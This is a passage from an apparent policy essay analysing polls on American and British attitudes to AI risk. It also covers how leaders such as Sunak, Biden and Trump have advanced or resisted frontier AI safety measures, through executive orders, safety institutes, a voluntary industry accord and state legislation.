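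Gallup's longer trend shows why a single year's change can mislead. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The rise, unlike the earlier fall, coincided with Trump's most vocal support for the industry, but it only brought opinion almost back to where it had been under Biden.

Data centers made AI a local issue. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 percent of voters wanted to restrict data center construction, including 69 percent of Democrats, 55 percent of independents and 43 percent of Republicans. People can easily judge utility bills, noise and land use without help from a party, which may explain why opinion on data centers changed so much faster than opinion on regulation.

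News of failures may have added to the unease. Reuters linked public concern to reports of malfunctioning AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and intrusions into company systems. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems.

The warnings from company leaders in September and Trump's reply came at almost the same time, so surveys cannot easily separate their effects. A voter who became more worried that month might have been responding to Amodei, reacting against Trump or both. Britain offers a partial comparison, because few British voters take their party's position from an American president. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also rose there in the same weeks, after a series of public warnings. This suggests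 that the warnings alone could have raised worry in the United States. If Trump's posts had an effect, they probably limited the rise among his own supporters.

### The argument about China

Trump gave his supporters a reason for his position, that a slowdown would give China the lead. The experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues suggests that voters may accept that reason without caring that it comes from Trump.

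There are signs that the argument about competing with China works better on Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries such as China should be a high priority in AI policy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll, published two days after Trump's posts, in which many Americans, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping the lead in AI. In that poll, 63 percent of people thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce the risk.

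Support for caution on AI depends on how firmly the poll question ties caution to falling behind. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, voters chose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and advancing rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities of Republicans and conservatives. Fox mentioned China only as a reason for speed, so voters could suppose that the United States might be careful and still stay ahead. Politico told respondents that slowing down might mean falling behind. Wording had a similar effect in polls on space exploration, where support for going to the Moon shrank once the question mentioned the cost.

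In Annenberg's spring survey, only 4 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on American competition with China, and 40 percent expected a negative one. The question is ambiguous, because a "negative" effect could mean that the United States loses or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Either way, the argument about China probably appeals more to fear than to confidence.

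These polls cannot show whether Trump created this concern. Republicans have long been warier of China than Democrats have, and in March 2025, 81 percent of Republicans distrusted China to regulate AI, compared with 73 percent of Democrats. Trump may have picked an argument his supporters already believed, as Canes-Wrone's work on presidential appeals would suggest.

### Wording and sponsors

Groups that campaign for or against AI regulation can commission polls and word the questions to get favorable answers without lying. *Trump and AI* does not name a sponsor, which does not make its results wrong, but readers cannot tell what the sponsor hoped to find. Its questions also lean toward one conclusion. Respondents first rate Trump's handling of AI, then choose between "safety" and "innovation", and then say which of the two Trump puts first. Hardly anyone is against safety, and respondents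 give up nothing by choosing it, so unsurprisingly 76 percent did. The next question then makes it easy for them to notice that Trump disagrees.

The 73 percent of Republicans who put safety first are therefore weaker evidence of support for regulation than they appear. The 58 percent in Annenberg's survey who thought the government had done too little are better evidence, because Annenberg also offered "too much" and "about the right amount" as answers and did not reverse the question or its order between surveys. Annenberg's result and the 61 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll put Republican support for more regulation at around six in ten, a clear majority but smaller than the advocacy-style question produces. Neither pollster asked specifically about safety tests, so Republican support for those could be higher or lower.

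Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a "not sure" option. In *Trump and AI*, 19 percent of likely voters approved of Trump's handling of AI, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent were not sure. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found 31 percent approving and 67 percent disapproving, with almost nobody undecided. The polls sampled different groups, but the results probably differ mainly because many people with no firm view will choose a side when a pollster expects an answer. A leader could change these people's opinions most easily.

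Questions about catastrophe vary even more. The table shows four results from polls taken between late May and October 2026.

| What people said | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63 |
| Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33 |
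| If anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22 |

A president who wanted to claim public backing for a slowdown in AI development could cite the first figure to argue that most Americans fear extinction, and one who opposed a slowdown could cite the last to argue that few do. The poll results are compatible, because a person can think that AI could destroy humanity, doubt that the risk is high and reject the claim that disaster is certain.

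Changing the wording of a poll question about AI sometimes has little effect on the answers. After researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about the proposal, one with no context, one with the argument for a pause and one with arguments on both sides. Support was 58, 61 and 60 percent respectively. People may have settled on a cautious view of AI early, before taking cues from either party.

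## What a head of government can do about frontier AI safety

Large majorities of Americans favor caution on AI, so a president who wants action has less persuading to do than Kennedy had over the Moon. People in other countries hold similar views. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety ahead of innovation than one that put innovation first, and the preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Left-right ideology made no difference across the seven countries combined, though it could still matter in one of them.

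A leader's main task is therefore to get officials, legislators and companies to act on a preference the public already holds. One British prime minister and two American presidents have tried this since 2023.

### Sunak's speech and the British institute

On October 26, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke about AI at the Royal Society, the academy that Thatcher had addressed on the climate 35 years earlier. He warned that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of it. He also told people not to lose sleep over this and said his government would not rush to regulate. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models.

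Six days later his government opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to keep risks below thresholds set in advance and to be appropriately open with governments about how they did so.

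The speech probably caused little of this, because it publicized decisions Sunak had already made. He had announced the summit in June 2023, and the institute grew out of a task force he had set up that spring.

The British government's survey of attitudes to data and AI cannot show whether the speech changed opinion. More than 4,000 people took part in the late summer of 2023 and a similar number in the summer of 2024, enough for a change of more than about 2 points to be statistically significant. But in the nearly twelve months between the two rounds, Britain held a general election and many more people tried chatbots, which could also have changed opinion.

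The Labour government that replaced Sunak's kept the institute. By late 2024 the institute was testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. Sunak never asked Parliament for a law requiring companies to cooperate, so the institute's access to models depended on the companies' consent.

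### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden began with voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to test their systems internally and with outside experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Promises that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available.

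Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share their safety test results. No model known at the time had used that much computing power. The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute and in September 2024 proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

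The order also became a partisan issue. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it. Trump did so within hours of taking office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it, and did not need a vote in Congress.

The institute survived the repeal, as its British counterpart survived a change of government. Trump's officials renamed it twice, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A testing body can therefore outlast the leader who founded it but lose some of its independence under the next one.

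### Trump's June order

Trump planned to sign an AI order on May 21, 2026, but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concern that the order could make American AI less competitive.

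The narrower version he signed on June 2 asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also told agencies to look for software weaknesses that such models could exploit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that giving access is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out a licensing system. Agencies had until August 1 to design the arrangement (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) and finished it in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

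The order won Trump some credit from Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for much stricter rules. According to California Insider, Sanders said it was "good news" that Trump had acknowledged a real threat, but that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect people.

### The September accord

On September 29, two weeks after calling warnings about AI a hoax, Trump signed an agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its official name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says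 top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed with a White House task force on the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
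| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The report is due within 120 days of mid-October, so it should arrive by mid-February 2027.

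Trump's part in this is hard to separate from other causes. The accord followed public warnings from the companies' leaders and disclosures that AI models had been involved in hacking, so he was reacting to events and the news, as Edwards and Wood found presidents usually do. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. But Trump did get six competitors to accept common deadlines of about nine weeks after signing, which they had not done on their own.

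### Where the states ignored Trump

Trump's order of December 2025 told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to withhold some federal grants. Six months later, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). States including Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed limits on chatbots, many of them to protect children. The White House had said it would not target laws that protected children, so the number of these laws overstates how much the states defied Trump.

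Illinois defied him more directly. On July 6, 2026, its Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, signed a law on the largest AI models, which earn more than $500 million a year and take enormous computing power to train. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that legislators modeled it on laws that California and New York had adopted in late 2025. The companies must have plans for preventing disasters such as a biological attack. Illinois added a requirement for a yearly independent audit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Nearly every legislator supported the bill, including Republicans. Pritzker signed it almost three months before Trump announced voluntary audits.

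Trump's opposition did work in some places. A similar bill in Utah's legislature stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed". In Florida the Republican speaker of the House refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill because Trump wanted the federal government in charge. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Both stalled bills were in states that Republicans control. Trump's opposition seems to influence legislators who need his goodwill and to have little effect on anyone else.

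Some Republicans running in the November 2026 elections also kept their distance from Trump. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) gives three examples. Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development until the government could catch up, and called for a one-year halt to new data centers in the state. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centers pay for the utilities they use. Ken Paxton in Texas campaigned for limits on chatbots that talk to minors, but took no position on the wider risks. Three candidates are too few to show how common such dissent was. Rogers's Democratic opponent still attacked him over Trump's statements, so rejecting a president's position may not protect a candidate from attacks over it.

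### How AI becomes a party issue among legislators

Near-unanimous votes like the one in Illinois may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, covers how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022, before the parties had clear positions. It draws on four cases of AI regulation in three states and a survey emailed to 7,355 legislators, of whom 129 from 44 states responded.

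In the survey, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent called its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted something looser.

Only 2 percent of legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. They included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error for a difference between the parties is about 18 points. The split over formal regulation is much larger than that, but there could be a sizable difference even where the survey found none.

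The researchers identify four triggers that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. The table shows the vote results. The researchers count the two Illinois measures as one case.

| State and year | What the law does | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opens to the public the workings of software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial | Unanimous |
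| Illinois, 2019 | Makes employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews their video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Makes some of these employers report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Makes insurers test for discrimination in pricing and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricts facial recognition by police and schools | Some Republicans in favor |

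In Idaho, supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, supporters argued for transparency instead and dropped a requirement that the software be free from bias. The bill then passed easily. Illinois moved from a simple notice to a reporting rule about race, and the bill lost Republican votes even though the rule had no means of enforcement.

Two Colorado bills suggest that witnesses matter too. Insurers and civil rights groups took opposite sides on the 2021 bill, and no academics testified. In 2022 six academics supported the bill to limit facial recognition, and the party split was less complete. The bills dealt with different subjects, so the academics may not have caused the difference. In the survey, however, legislators of both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on AI's ethical and social effects.

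An industry that stands to lose business from a technology can also be an ally. Idaho's bail industry helped draft the transparency bill because the software could lead courts to release more people without bail.

Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step, and Republicans to prevent stronger ones. The study covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict stopped a bill. It also ends before ChatGPT's release and includes no case in which a president intervened, as Trump did in Utah.

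The Illinois law of 2026 is a partial exception to the pattern. Its outside audit is a stronger tool than a notice to job applicants, yet Republicans voted for the law. It addresses disasters caused by AI models, a new problem that was not part of an old dispute between the parties. A leader who talks about catastrophic accidents and weapons may therefore keep the support of more of the other party's legislators than one who talks about racial bias, though that focus would leave out people harmed by biased systems.

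### Five ways to press for action

For a leader who wants stricter safeguards on frontier AI, a major speech would be the simplest first step. Thatcher's speech preceded a real change in how British newspapers covered the climate, and an address on AI might give legislators a reason to hold hearings. But Howell and colleagues found no sign in their experiments that presidential addresses change views on policy. A speech could also do harm by leading the other party's voters to see the issue as belonging to the leader's side, and the gap between the parties on global warming widened during Clinton's 1997 campaign. Most of that widening came from Democrats moving toward Clinton, however, and a leader who stays silent leaves the argument to others. Because attention usually fades within months, the speech should come when a bill is close to a vote.

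Tying the speech to an order or a new body gives officials something to do after public attention fades. The best evidence for this approach is the British and American institutes, and Clinton's council on the Year 2000 bug is another example. In a polarized country, the opposition may promise to repeal whatever the leader signs, as Republicans did with Biden's order. Critics could also argue that an order takes pressure off the legislature to pass a lasting law. Biden's case partly supports them, since his reporting requirement disappeared while the institute remained. This suggests concentrating on an organization with staff, expertise and working relationships with companies, which a successor has more reason to keep than a reporting rule. Such an organization is still exposed to pressure if it depends on the executive for its money and orders, and only the legislature can give it firmer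 protection.

A joint statement with the opposition deals with the problem of repeal more directly. Both American parties told the public the same thing about the Year 2000 bug, and both main Australian parties backed the age limit for social media. Druckman and colleagues found that people judge arguments more on their merits when the parties' positions seem close. Getting the opposition to agree is the difficulty, but it may be more willing than the government's own members to support a prime minister who wants safeguards. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analyzed speeches from 33 parliaments and found that governing parties were more likely to describe AI's effect on work as an opportunity, while opposition parties tended to emphasize threats and regulation. The study covers only jobs, so it is limited evidence about attitudes to other AI risks.

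In the United States, the parties' preferences on formal regulation probably make agreement harder. When a bipartisan group in the House proposed a national framework in June 2026, important members of both parties attacked it. Critics argue that joint statements produce only what the less willing side will accept. Events in Illinois in 2021 support this argument, since the weak law of 2019 lost Republican votes as soon as legislators tried to strengthen it. The audit requirement of 2026 suggests that a stronger rule can still win support from both parties if they negotiate it before either publicly opposes it.

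A leader could also stay in the background and let people outside politics make the case. Page and colleagues found that each news story in which an expert favored a policy was associated with a much larger rise in support than a story about the president, and Colorado's academics may have helped win Republican votes. The vaccine advertisement with Trump suggests that an unexpected politician can also persuade his own side. This approach could fail if voters come to see the experts as partisan, or if the experts disagree in public, which may have happened over global warming in 1997. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI models also work for companies that sell them. When Amodei called for restraint, a listener could reasonably wonder whether restraint would help his company. Experts cannot write laws or answer to voters, so a leader who takes this course still has to decide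 what to do with their advice, and needs a source of advice that doesn't depend on the companies.

Quiet negotiation avoids most of the risk of backlash, because most voters never learn the leader's position. It can also produce agreements with a rival government. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Rugaber and colleagues, even though Trump said he did not want to cooperate much. Samuel Kernell argues that public appeals make compromise harder, which also supports private talks.

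But industry lobbyists have their greatest advantage when few voters are watching. Trump's order of May 2026 shrank after private calls from people in the industry. Canes-Wrone argues that publicity gives voters more weight in Congress, and a leader who negotiates quietly might lose that benefit. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, Congress left to itself would choose 3 and voters want 7. If voters' wishes count for a fifth of the decision, the result is 3.8. If publicity raises their share to half, the result is 5, which is closer to what a leader who wants 6 is after. Advocates of quiet talks would reply that a public fight may also harden the other party's legislators, which would lower the 3. For a law that needs votes from both parties, it is probably better to negotiate first and publicize the result once the other side has signed.

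### When the leader plays down the risk

In the same example, publicity would hurt a president who wants light rules. If Trump wanted a strictness of 2, publicity would move the result from 3.8 to 5. He might have achieved more by saying nothing, because his September posts called attention to an issue on which most voters, including most Republicans, wanted more regulation than he did.

His quiet methods have worked better. The one-sentence Utah memo stopped a bill. Revoking Biden's order took only a signature, and joining the Colorado lawsuit required no vote. Blocking a law is easier than passing one, because a president or a speaker can block it alone, while passing it requires many people to agree.

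Other people also limit what such a leader can do. State legislators have their own voters, and candidates in close races can disown an unpopular position. Company leaders can speak for themselves, and in September 2026 several did, so Trump could not use them as trusted messengers for the view that the dangers were a hoax. Two weeks later he signed a safety accord with them. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes mounting calls for tighter rules as the background to the accord.

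The accord may still serve a president who wants to avoid regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies rather than regulating them. Legislators who want a reason not to act can now say that the companies have hired auditors. But if the auditors report serious problems, supporters of regulation could quote the accord's sentence about future laws.
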